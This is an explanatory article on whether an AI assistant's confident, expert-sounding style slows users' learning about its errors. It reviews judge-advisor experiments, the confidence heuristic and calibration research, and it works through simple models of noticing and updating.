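# Does an authoritative presentation style slow users' learning about an AI system's errors?

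## What the question asks and how learning from advice is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and give advice in ordinary language. Their answers are usually fluent and well organised, but some are wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that by 2025 more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and that most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance. People who use the same assistant repeatedly have a chance to learn how often it is wrong and on which topics, which a single answer can't show them. Research on advice and on how people use AI has not settled whether an authoritative style slows this learning.

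A payroll clerk might ask an AI assistant five or six questions a day. Nearly all its answers about ordinary salaries are right, but about a third of its answers about staff who live in one country and work in another are wrong. It sounds equally confident in every answer. The clerk finds out about some mistakes weeks later from a tax office letter, and never finds out about others. If she is learning, her estimate of how often the assistant is wrong should move towards the true rate, and she should recognise that the errors are mostly in answers about cross-border staff. She should then check those answers and keep relying on the others. If she stopped using the assistant altogether, she would have learned something too, but she would lose the good answers.

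An authoritative style could affect a user in several ways that are easy to confuse. It could make her trust the assistant more on the first day. It could make her overlook a mistake in a particular answer, which is a failure of error detection. Or it could slow her learning about errors, meaning the change, over repeated use, in her estimate of how often and where the assistant is wrong, and in her reliance on it. Higher trust on the first day or one missed mistake doesn't show that learning is slower. It also isn't obvious whether the style would slow learning or speed it up, since psychologists have proposed both a confidence heuristic (people treat a more confident advisor as more accurate) and a calibration hypothesis (confident advisors lose more credibility than hesitant ones once people see they are wrong).

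### What makes a style authoritative

An authoritative style is any presentation that signals knowledge or certainty apart from the content. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) call its form in language models "expert mimicry", giving as examples citations, structured responses, assertive phrasing and a confident tone. A commercial assistant tends to combine all of these features, but experimenters have to separate them, and the features turn out to be rather different from one another.

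Wording is the narrowest of them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took explanations that an AI model had written for moral judgements and changed only the markers of certainty. The hedged version marked uncertainty with words like "might" and "possibly", the middle one used "likely", and the confident one used "definitely" and "without doubt". They checked that the edits had not altered surface features such as length. Ibrahim and colleagues note from earlier work that readers tend to take a sentence without any marker as a confident assertion, so an assistant can sound sure of everything without ever using the word "definitely".

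Confidence can also be stated as a number. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), people saw an AI's answer with a percentage beside it and no prose. Stated confidence, whether in words or numbers, can vary from one answer to the next, so it can help users judge which answers to doubt. A job title can't do this because it stays the same on good answers and bad. Calibration is the match between an advisor's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated advisor attaches 90%, nine in ten are right, while for an overconfident advisor it might be perhaps six in ten. A user who works out that the overconfident advisor's "90%" really means 60% has learned something useful about its errors.

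Professional titles usually come with a professional register, meaning the vocabulary, tone and way of reasoning that readers associate with an expert. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested the effects of title and register separately. They wrote financial advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same, and showed it with the correct source label, an incorrect one or none. The writing style affected a wider range of the 285 American participants' judgments than the label did. An expert label mostly raised their estimate of how much the source knew.

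Length and fluency of explanation belong on the list, with a reservation about length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) combined three levels of uncertainty wording with three lengths of explanation, and found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length brought no gain in accuracy. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are old, but the finding is about readers. However, lengthening an explanation, unlike changing "might" to "definitely", also adds content, and every added sentence is another place where an attentive reader might catch a mistake.

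### A judge-advisor trial, step by step

Much of the laboratory work on advice uses the judge-advisor experiment, which Woo (2025), in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, credits to the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. The judge is the person who has to decide. One trial runs like this:

1. The judge sees a problem and gives a first answer, often with a rating of how sure they are.
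2. The judge receives the advice.
3. The judge gives a final answer, and is free to use the advice or ignore it.
4. In some experiments the judge then finds out whether the advice was correct. This is outcome feedback.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 students answered 15 questions about historical dates. They later saw each question again, along with their own first estimate and one from an earlier participant. They earned a bonus for accuracy but never saw the correct answers. The basic procedure is the same when the advisor is an AI. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, predict one of two outcomes, rate their confidence on a seven-point scale, read the AI's prediction and explanation, and then predict again. They must also identify the features that the AI highlighted, which shows that they read the advice.

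Without the judge's first answer, a researcher who sees the judge and advisor end up in agreement can't tell whether the advice had any influence.

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure of influence is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the judge moves after hearing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

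Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears 140 from an advisor, and settles on 130. They moved 30 of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway to it, and 1 means they adopted it. Yaniv's students averaged only 0.27, although the advisors were about as accurate as the students. Woo puts the usual shift at 20 to 40%. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a weight of 0.41 for forecasts from a personal AI, which is about the top of that range, and 0.44 for those from a human expert.

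The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula divides by zero. When the two are close, small changes can produce extreme values: a judge who starts at 100, hears 101 and ends on 103 gets a weight of 3. Researchers often drop such trials or cap the values at 0 and 1, and the figures from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* rely on both methods. Averages can also hide differences between people. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice-taking as a mixture of the three responses in its title, so a mean weight of 0.4 could come from six people in ten ignoring the advice and four adopting it fully. In Yaniv's first study, 58% of the individual weights were 0.3 or lower and 22% were 0.7 or higher. In studies of learning, a falling average could therefore mean that everyone is growing slightly warier or that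 a few people have stopped using the advice altogether.

A high weight also doesn't show that the judge relied too much. Reliance is acting on advice, and overreliance is accepting wrong advice, so researchers need the true answer to identify it. Even then, overreliance is hard to judge with numerical advice, because averaging two wrong estimates can give a nearly correct one. Yaniv's paper includes a sample trial about when the Suez Canal opened, with a first estimate of 1905 and advice of 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so both figures are more than 35 years off, but their average is within two years of the correct date. Questions with one right and one wrong option suit the study of overreliance better, because researchers can count how often people switch to the advisor's answer separately for good and bad advice.

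Saying that one trusts an advisor is different from relying on it. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance strictly as behaviour. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, a confident tone made people less likely to flag errors, but their agreement with the AI's verdict and their stated trust hardly changed, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the effect. Kapadia and colleagues asked people whether they would feel comfortable following the advice, which measures intention rather than reliance.

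These measures may not carry over well to a chat assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that advice in a conversation doesn't arrive at one clear moment. A user may accept one sentence and reject the next, and the assistant's framing may shape the question before the user has formed a view. The payroll clerk, for example, never writes down a first answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the output users adopt over a whole session, which is closer to real use but makes influence harder to isolate.

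### Level and slope

Suppose two groups use the same assistant, with the same mistakes, for several weeks. One group gets plain wording and the other an authoritative style. The plain group accepts 70% of the wrong answers in the first week and 30% in the last, while the authoritative group accepts 85% and then 45%. The authoritative group accepts more wrong answers throughout, but acceptance falls by 40 percentage points in both groups. The style therefore raises the level of reliance without changing the slope, which is the speed at which reliance falls as errors mount.

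Now suppose the authoritative group's acceptance of wrong answers had fallen only from 85% to 70%. That drop of 15 points, compared with 40 points in the other group, would mean the style had slowed learning. An experimenter who tested people only in the first week would see 85% in the authoritative group and 70% in the other group in either case.

A level effect harms people who act on the extra wrong answers, but it can be temporary. Li and Steyvers had 200 people judge, over 50 trials, whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence and immediate feedback. The AI was right half the time in every condition. In the first ten trials, people with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers, against 48% among people whose AI stated its confidence in the standard way. In the last ten trials, the figures were 19% and 18%. Learning was about as easy as it could be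 in this study, because a confidence number was the only element of style and people saw whether the AI had been right after every judgement. The result therefore can't be assumed to hold for an assistant that writes in an authoritative style and is rarely corrected.

A small difference between two slopes can appear or disappear depending on the scale used. Statistical models of yes-or-no choices usually work in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of accepting an answer. A change of one percentage point is larger in log-odds near 0% or 100% than near 50%. In the invented example where both groups fall by 40 points, the authoritative group falls slightly further in log-odds (1.94 against 1.69). A larger difference, such as a fall of 15 points against one of 40, would appear on either scale.

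### The experiment that would settle it

To test whether a presentation style slows learning, a researcher would randomly assign each participant one style for the whole study. Every group would get the same answers with the same errors in the same places, because people who see fewer errors have less to learn from. Each participant would work through many answers, so that their reliance on the system has time to fall.

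The experiment would also vary outcome feedback, with some participants getting it immediately, others getting it late or only some of the time, and the rest getting none. Without feedback, users have to notice errors themselves, and they learn nothing from the ones they overlook. A style that makes errors hard to spot therefore has much less effect when the experimenter reveals every error.

The analysis could then fit a model such as:

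log-odds of accepting a wrong answer = a + b × style + c × trial + d × (style × trial)

Here style is 0 for plain and 1 for authoritative, and trial counts the answers so far. The term b is the difference between the two styles in initial reliance on wrong answers. The term c is the slope under plain wording, which is negative if people learn. The main term of interest is d, the style-by-trial interaction. If c is negative and d is positive, reliance on wrong answers falls more slowly under the authoritative style. The researcher would run the same model on right answers to see whether people had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more suspicious of all answers.

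A study can show that people learn in each condition without estimating d. Li and Steyvers report reliable improvement under all four of their confidence schemes, with slopes for accuracy between 0.049 and 0.064, but they report no test of whether those slopes differ from one another. Most studies have only some of the features needed to answer the question.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Answers per person | Outcome feedback |
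|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Certainty wording, errors in the reasoning | 1 | None |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Register, source label | 4, then a ranking | None |
| Li and Steyvers | Calibration of a stated percentage | 50 | After every answer |
| Jones and colleagues | Accuracy of the assistant, feedback | 5 conversations | For some participants only |

Jones and colleagues come closest to ordinary use, since they let people converse freely and compared those who got feedback with those who did not, but they did not vary how confident or expert the assistant sounded. Park and colleagues isolate the change in style best, but they gave each person only one answer, so they could not observe learning. Inferring an effect on learning from a study of style requires assuming that people who overlook an error because of a confident tone do not find out about it some other way. For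 the payroll clerk, whether this holds depends on how many of the mistakes the tax office catches.

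## Why a confident style could slow learning, or speed it up

When the tax office writes to the payroll clerk that an answer was wrong, she learns of the mistake however the assistant worded it. A confident style could still slow her learning by discouraging her from checking answers, so that she misses more mistakes. It could also speed up her learning, because when a mistake comes to light, she might hold it against the assistant more for having sounded so sure.

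### Confidence in place of accuracy

The confidence heuristic began in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another. Thomas and McFadyen proposed it in 1995. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends choosing between two restaurants. One friend has heard good reports of one restaurant, and the other knows nothing about either. The informed friend speaks more confidently, the other agrees, and both eat at the better restaurant even if nobody explains why. This depends on speakers showing confidence in proportion to what they know, and on listeners letting confidence persuade them. Thomas and McFadyen proved that people who want the same outcome but hold different information can reliably reach the best joint choice this way.

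So the heuristic is sensible in the right setting. Pulford and colleagues limit it to people with common interests, and point out that a customer has good reason to discount a used-car dealer's confident promises. Someone asking an AI assistant about payroll rules may see no such reason. But if the assistant sounds equally sure of everything, regardless of how much it knows, the user can't use its confidence to judge which answers to trust.

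In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked students to compare two fictional financial advisors, one fairly well calibrated and the other overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one. In one experiment, confidence also affected how many correct judgments they thought each advisor had made. A user who remembers a confident advisor as more accurate than it was will learn less from experience.

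The heuristic doesn't influence everyone equally. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, but the difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain.

### Why a confident error might cost more

The calibration hypothesis comes from research on witnesses. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error in testimony damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. After an error, a less confident witness could even seem more credible than a confident one.

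MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, argue that credibility depends on whether people had good grounds for believing what they said. Unlike a hesitant wrong answer, a confident one shows that the speaker couldn't tell they didn't know, which makes their confidence on other matters less reliable. One confidently wrong answer about cross-border pay could therefore make the clerk doubt every other answer given in the same tone.

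To react like this, people have to keep track of confidence and accuracy together, which takes effort. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults found poorly calibrated informants less credible, but children of five and six did not. Adults also used calibration less well when they had to do a second task at the same time. People usually consult an AI assistant in the middle of another task, so they may be more like the distracted adults.

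Even attentive people may make only crude use of what they know about an adviser's calibration. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers or take their confidence at face value?* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 participants watched two fictional advisers make 120 decisions each, with the right answer shown every time. They then chose between the advisers on new trials where the two disagreed. In one pairing, the advisers were equally accurate but one was overconfident, so the best strategy was to follow that adviser only when they were more than about 15 percentage points surer than the other. On average, participants did not discount the overconfident adviser's confidence, though individuals varied widely. They did seem to resist the overconfident adviser somewhat, since a more confident adviser had extra influence only in the pairing where that adviser was well calibrated. Stanciu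 and Fiser are cautious about this contrast because of the individual variation.

### The presumption of calibration

Tenney's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*, offers a way to reconcile the two ideas. Under her "presumption of calibration" hypothesis, people with no relevant evidence assume that an informant's confidence matches their accuracy, so confidence is persuasive. Once people can compare the informant's confidence with the facts, it persuades them only if it has matched accuracy.

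*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) points out that the presumption and the heuristic lead to the same behaviour when nobody knows how accurate the advisor is. When accuracy information is available, someone relying on the heuristic may still go by confidence, while someone who had merely presumed calibration will switch to the evidence. An experiment without feedback on accuracy can show that people trust confident advisors more, but not whether the presumption or the heuristic is the reason.

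The reconciliation leaves a gap, however, because a confident style may also affect how much of the evidence users notice.

### A simple model of noticing and updating

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but it shows how noticing errors and reacting to them combine. Let v be the share of a system's answers that a user believes to be right. After each answer she moves v part of the way towards what she has just seen:

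new v = v + a × (outcome − v)

The outcome is 1 if the answer seemed right and 0 if she noticed an error. The learning rate, a, is between 0 and 1. Psychologists call this the Rescorla–Wagner rule and first used it to describe conditioning in animals. With a learning rate of 0.1, a user at 0.90 falls to 0.81 after a noticed error and rises to 0.91 after an apparent success.

An error that she doesn't notice counts as a success, because it looks like one to her. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, and q the share of wrong answers that she notices. She then sees an error in e × q of all answers and a success in the rest. Her estimate stops drifting when it equals the average outcome she sees:

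v = 1 − eq

The true accuracy is 1 − e, so she ends up too trusting unless she notices every error.

Suppose 40% of a system's answers are wrong, and a user notices half of the errors when the wording is plain. Her estimate of the system's accuracy settles at 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, though the true figure is 0.60. If a confident style reduces the share of errors she notices to 40%, her estimate settles at 0.84. Of that 24-point gap, 20 points come from errors she would have missed anyway and 4 come from the style. Those 4 points don't go away with more use, because she counts every error she misses as a correct answer.

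The confident style also delays her learning. If she starts at 0.95 with a learning rate of 0.1, her average estimate drops below 0.85 after 11 answers under plain wording and after 23 under the confident style. She reacts to a noticed error the same way in both cases. Slower learning in an experiment could therefore come entirely from missed errors.

The lasting bias depends on assuming that the user counts an answer as right unless she notices an error. She might instead update her estimate only after checking an answer. If she checked answers at random and always learned whether they were right, her estimate would approach 0.60, and checking fewer answers would only slow it down. Real users probably do some of both. The clerk may suspend judgment on an answer she plans to look up, but if she reads a wrong answer and notices nothing odd, she can't tell it from a right one.

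### When noticed errors count for more, or less

The learning rule already accounts for part of the idea that confident errors surprise people more, because a noticed error lowers a high estimate more than a low one. Suppose two users have a learning rate of 0.2, and one expects 90% of answers to be right while the other expects 70%. A single noticed error lowers their estimates to 72% and 56%. The more trusting user loses 18 points and the other loses 14, but the first still trusts the system more. This kind of surprise can narrow the gap in trust, but it can't produce the reversal that Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found with witnesses.

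A reversal needs an extra penalty for confident errors. Let a noticed error move the estimate k times as strongly as a success. Successes now pull v up in proportion to (1 − eq) × (1 − v), and noticed errors pull it down in proportion to k × eq × v. The two pulls balance when

v = (1 − eq) ÷ (1 − eq + k × eq)

When k = 1, the result is the same as before. In the example, where the confident style cuts noticing from 50% to 40%, k has to be about 1.31 for her harsher reaction to make up for the extra errors she misses and bring her estimate down from 0.84 to 0.80, where it would be under plain wording. If k is 2, her estimate settles at 0.72, which is closer to the truth, so the confident style has helped her. To reach the true 0.60, k would have to be 3.5.

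| Style | Share of errors noticed (q) | Weight of a noticed error (k) | Where the estimate settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 1 | 0.80 |
| Confident | 40% | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| Confident | 40% | 1 | 0.84 |
| Confident | 40% | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| Confident | 40% | 2 | 0.72 |

There is some evidence that k can be above 1. Li and Steyvers fitted a related rule to data from people using an overconfident AI, and the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones. However, those people saw every error, and the rule works in log-odds.

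It could also be below 1, because people tend to explain away evidence against an advisor they already believe in. In *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017), 26 people bet on whether each of three fictional financial advisors would predict a stock correctly, and saw after each bet whether the advisor had been right. One advisor was right half the time, yet over 36 rounds people bet on him 67% of the time.

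Leong and Zaki explain this with high initial expectations and a bias in learning. In their model, someone who expects an advisor to do well treats an error partly as a success. The fraction treated as a success is the difference between the expected accuracy and 0.5, so it is 0.3 for someone who expects 80% accuracy. Suppose this person is unsure whether the advisor is good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time). An error is five times as likely from the poor advisor (0.5 against 0.1), so it is strong evidence. When 0.3 of the error is treated as a success, the likelihoods become 0.5 and 0.34, and the error is only about one and a half times as likely from the poor advisor.

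The three advisors in this experiment differed in accuracy, not in how confident they sounded, so the experiment didn't test style. But it suggests how higher trust on the first day could slow learning. If an authoritative style raises a user's expectations, the same bias would make her discount the first errors she sees. In a second experiment, Leong and Zaki changed people's initial expectations, and those with well-calibrated expectations no longer showed the optimism.

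Whether k is above or below 1 probably depends on how a user explains a confident mistake. She will discount it if she attributes it to bad luck or an unusually hard question, but give it more weight if she takes it as a sign that the assistant can't tell when it is wrong.

### A more accurate system gives fewer lessons

On average, a user notices her first error after 1 ÷ (e × q) answers, where e is the share of answers that are wrong and q is the share of errors she notices. When 40% of answers are wrong, that is 5 answers if she notices half of the errors and about 6 if she notices 40% of them. When 5% are wrong, the averages rise to 40 and 50 answers. Many users wait longer than average. At the 5% error rate, 36% of users who notice half of the errors would still not have noticed one after 40 answers, compared with 45% of those who notice 40%.

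When errors are rare, the user still underestimates the error rate by the same proportion as for the less accurate system, although the bias looks small. With 5% of answers wrong, the user's estimates of accuracy settle at 0.975 and 0.98 instead of 0.95, so the error rate the user believes in is half of the true rate in one case and 40% of it in the other.

Users who rarely notice errors may also forget each one before they notice the next. With a learning rate of 0.1, noticing an error lowers a user's estimate of the system's reliability from 0.98 to 0.88, and 17 apparently good answers bring it back to 0.98. If she notices one error in every 50 answers, then most of the time she trusts the system as if the last error had never happened. This result depends on a learning rule that gives recent answers the most weight, and a user who kept a written tally of mistakes would not forget so quickly.

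The payroll clerk has a further difficulty, because her assistant's errors cluster in cross-border questions. Suppose she asks one such question a week, and a third of the answers are wrong. If she notices half of the errors, she will first catch one after six weeks on average, and if she notices 40%, after seven and a half. To learn where the assistant fails, she also has to connect that error with the topic. If she only lowers her opinion of the assistant in general, dozens of correct answers about ordinary salaries will soon restore it.

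### What to expect with full, costly and absent feedback

| Outcome feedback | Confidence heuristic | Calibration hypothesis | Presumption of calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Users go on trusting the confident system more | Trust in the confident system falls further and can end lower | Users trust it more at first, then judge it by its record |
| Costly | Users check confident answers less and learn more slowly | Only users who pay for feedback penalise confident errors | The initial trust lasts until a user checks |
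| Absent | Users trust the confident system more throughout | No penalty, because errors stay hidden | Users trust the confident system more throughout |

With full feedback, users see every error, so their trust can settle at different levels only if they weigh errors differently. In the example with 40% wrong answers, an error weight (k) of 1 brings users' estimate of accuracy to the true 0.60. A weight of 1.31 lowers it to 0.53, so a confident style would leave users too suspicious, while a weight of 0.7 leaves it at 0.68. Experiments with full feedback can therefore measure k well, but they can't show whether a confident style hides errors in ordinary use.

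When feedback takes time or money, users decide how much of it to get. Sah and colleagues predicted that many people would rely on confidence in this situation. A user who trusts the system may then check less, find fewer errors and trust it more. In an extreme case, the share of errors she catches equals her doubt, so at 80% trust she catches 20% of them. Setting q = 1 − v in the model makes v rise to 1, even though 40% of the answers are wrong. Real users are unlikely to be so trusting, but a style that discourages checking pushes them in that direction.

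*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) proposes that people who get no feedback judge advisors by how often the advisors agree with them, and give more weight to agreement or disagreement when they are sure of their own answer. In one experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots and heard advice from four virtual advisors. Even the participants who never learned the right answers could tell better advisors from worse ones.

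Simple agreement is a blurred measure of accuracy, however. With two possible answers, a user who is right a share A of the time agrees with an independent advisor who is right a share B of the time on

A × B + (1 − A) × (1 − B)

of the questions. A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate advisor on 66% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. A gap of 30 points in accuracy has shrunk to 12 points in agreement.

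The method fails when the user and the advisor make the same mistakes. An assistant that shared all of the user's mistakes, and made no others, would always agree with her and seem perfect, even if it was right only 70% of the time. This could easily happen to the clerk if she and the assistant misunderstand the cross-border rules in the same way. It could also happen if she reads the assistant's answer before thinking about the question, because she then has no independent opinion to compare it with and may adopt a confident answer as her own.

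## Experiments with human advisors who are confident and wrong

Much of the evidence on confident errors comes from experiments with real or fictional human advisors. An experimenter can script two advisors to give the same answers and differ only in how confident they sound.

### Two financial advisors with the same record

In experiments published by Price and Stone (2004), college students read two fictional advisors' forecasts for 24 stocks. As Sah and colleagues describe the design, the advisors always leaned the same way on a stock, but one was 15 percentage points more confident. If the moderate advisor gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the overconfident one gave it 80%. Both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks, and the students got feedback on this. Wake Forest University (2001) reported that most students still thought the overconfident advisor knew more.

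The students seem to have had all the feedback they needed and to have learned little from it. But a student who compared the two advisors stock by stock could reasonably have concluded that the overconfident one was better. Suppose the moderate advisor always says 75% and the overconfident one always says 90%, and both are right on 18 of 24 stocks. On those 18, the overconfident advisor is closer to the truth. Over all 24, the overconfident advisor's forecasts miss by 30 percentage points on average and the moderate advisor's by 37.5. The moderate advisor does better only on a score that gives large misses more weight, such as the average squared error (0.19 against 0.21, where lower is better).

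Sah and colleagues raise a similar objection and add two more. The students made no forecasts of their own and don't seem to have had money at stake, so they had little reason to keep track. And a gap of 15 points may have been too small for them to notice that one advisor was overconfident.

But laziness is probably not the whole explanation. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to prefer the overconfident advisor more strongly than other students did. Palmeira and Heath later found that reflective thinkers see more expertise in moderate confidence, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

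### Witnesses caught in an error

The experiments on witnesses made the error much easier to notice. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the first, in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some uncertainty. In half the versions, the witness got a detail wrong, saying that the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

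Students found the sure witness more credible than the unsure one when there was no error, but less credible when there was one. The error also did little harm to the prosecution's case if the witness had admitted uncertainty. Students were then as likely to convict as they were after hearing a sure witness who had made no mistake.

In a second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first they believed the confident witness. Then the same people learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, which had nothing to do with the accident, and they found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses and found that whom people believed depended on whether a witness had been confident about the right things, not on confidence or accuracy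 alone.

These results suggest that a confident error can badly damage a user's trust in an AI assistant once the user learns of it. They don't show how often users would notice such errors on their own, because the experimenters pointed out the error. They also don't show how trust develops over many answers, because each participant judged a single case.

### Guessing weights with every error in view

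Sah and colleagues wanted to know which result would hold when people made repeated decisions with money at stake. Their 184 participants, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. For each photograph, participants divided 100% of their belief among 14 ten-pound bands between 90 and 230 pounds. An advisor who had supposedly seen a full-length picture then named one band and said how sure they were, and participants could revise their guesses. More accurate guesses earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

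Each participant had the same advisor throughout. Confident advisors averaged 95% confidence and hesitant ones averaged 30%. Half the advisors of each kind were right about all of the first five photographs, and the other half were wrong about all five, by 20 to 40 pounds. Participants saw the true weight after each of these photographs. For the last five, every advisor named the correct band without saying how sure they were, and participants got no feedback. This tested whether an advisor's reputation lasted.

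At the end, participants rated their advisor on six qualities, such as competence and reliability, which the researchers averaged into a credibility score. Confident advisors who had been wrong scored lowest, at 2.23, compared with 2.84 for equally inaccurate but hesitant advisors. Among accurate advisors, confidence raised the score from 3.67 to 4.00. These ratings fit the calibration hypothesis.

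People thought less of an advisor who had been confidently wrong than of one who had been hesitantly wrong, but they didn't reliably follow the confident one's advice any less. The average weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and confidence made no reliable difference to it for either group.

Sah and colleagues suggest that the weight of advice may be a noisier measure than the ratings, or that people are not fully aware of what influences them. Stanciu and Fiser point to the design, in which each advisor was either always right or always wrong in the first five rounds. Stated confidence therefore added no useful information, and a participant who only wanted to guess weights well could ignore it. They also raise the more worrying possibility that confident errors damage an advisor's reputation without making anyone discount the advisor's later advice.

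Confidence did not visibly help inaccurate advisors keep their influence when participants saw each error immediately. But the researchers averaged the weight of advice over several photographs, so they could not tell whether reliance on confident advisors fell at a different speed. A separate average for the first five photographs was similar (0.85 for accurate advisors and 0.50 for inaccurate ones), but it combines the first photograph, when participants did not yet know how accurate the advisor was, with the next four.

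### When checking costs something

For their second study, Sah and colleagues recruited 377 people and cut the task to five photographs. One group got free feedback on the advisor and another got none. A third group could buy the feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph, and a perfect guess earned two tickets.

| Feedback | Weight of advice, confident advisors | Weight of advice, hesitant advisors | Rated accuracy, accurate advisors | Rated accuracy, inaccurate advisors |
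|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| One ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The difference of 0.09 in the free-feedback group could be due to chance. Without feedback, people moved almost all the way to a confident advisor's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and could not tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones.

Participants seemed to have reservations about confident advisors whose record they didn't know, but followed their advice anyway. They rated confident, accurate advisors 4.41 for credibility when feedback showed that the advisors were right, but only 3.54 without feedback. Yet they gave the advice about the same weight either way, 0.84 with feedback and 0.89 without. Across the whole study, the correlation between rated credibility and weight of advice was only 0.20, compared with 0.44 in the first study. A survey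 that asks people how much they trust a confident source could therefore badly underestimate how much they rely on it.

A confident advisor also made people check less often. In the group that had to pay, 35% of those with a confident advisor bought feedback at least once, against 53% of those with a hesitant one. On average, people with a confident advisor bought it for about one photograph in eight (0.63 times), and those with a hesitant advisor for about one in three (1.58 times). How often people checked did not depend on whether the advisor was right.

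This is the most direct evidence from human advisors that a confident style could slow learning. People decided for themselves how much to find out, so the advisors' confidence could affect how many errors they saw as well as how they reacted to them. In experiments that fix the number of errors people see, confidence can only affect their reactions. Sah and colleagues assigned the advisors at random, so they could attribute the drop in checking to the advisors' confidence.

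The drop is large enough to matter in the simple model of noticing and updating, which treats an uncaught error as a correct answer. Suppose a system gets 40% of its answers wrong, and users catch 32% of the errors when it sounds hesitant but 13% when it sounds confident, matching the drop in the rate of buying. Each confident error they caught would then have to count about 2.7 times as much as a success for them to trust both versions equally. If users instead suspend judgment about answers they haven't checked, checking less only slows their learning.

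People who never bought feedback gave confident advice a weight of 0.83 and hesitant advice 0.42. Among those who bought it at least once, the weights were 0.67 and 0.68. Checking seems to have removed the effect of confidence, but participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the buyers may have differed from the others to begin with.

Checking a confident advisor less often can be reasonable. Someone who takes "95% sure" at face value expects feedback to confirm the answer, so paying for it seems pointless, while "30% sure" leaves much more to find out. If the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit of information, learning whether the advisor was right provides about 0.29 bits at 95% confidence and 0.88 bits at 30%. But this reasoning assumes that the advisor's confidence is justified, and people who don't check won't find out if it isn't.

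The experiment provides limited evidence about learning because it lasted only five rounds. The offer came before each photograph, so people made their first buying decision before hearing how confident their advisor was. Feedback on the fifth photograph came too late to improve another guess. Only the middle three decisions could both reflect the advisor's confidence and improve a later guess.

The advisors were also always right or always wrong, so a single purchase revealed nearly everything about an advisor's accuracy. The payroll clerk's assistant is right most of the time, so one check that finds no error tells her little. She would need to keep checking, and a confident style might therefore do more harm than it did in the experiment. Checking also takes her time and effort rather than money, and a wrong answer about tax could cost her employer far more than a lottery ticket.

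If less checking had slowed learning in the experiment, people should have been worse at telling accurate advisors from inaccurate ones when the advisors were confident. The credibility ratings in the group that paid show no reliable sign of this. For the weight of advice, the test of whether confidence changed the effect of accuracy fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.065). With 126 people divided among four kinds of advisor, the study could easily have missed a real effect. But it showed only that confidence reduced checking, so slower learning is still an inference.

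### Learning what an advisor's confidence is worth

Even someone who sees every error may not learn how to interpret an advisor's confidence. Stanciu and Fiser give the example of a student who needs help with an equation and has two classmates, Anna and Emma, who both scored 70% on the last maths test. Anna says she is 90% sure she can solve the equation, and Emma says 70%. After taking that test, though, Anna had expected a score of 100% and Emma 60%. If the student corrects for this, Anna's chance is nearer 60% and Emma's nearer 80%, so Emma is the better person to ask.

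Participants in the experiment watched advisers make 120 guesses about which of two pictures contained a certain kind of alien. The advisers moved a slider to show their answer and how sure they were. Every 30 rounds, participants saw a summary of each adviser's accuracy and average confidence. Participants then made 60 bets without seeing the pictures, relying on the advisers' conflicting answers.

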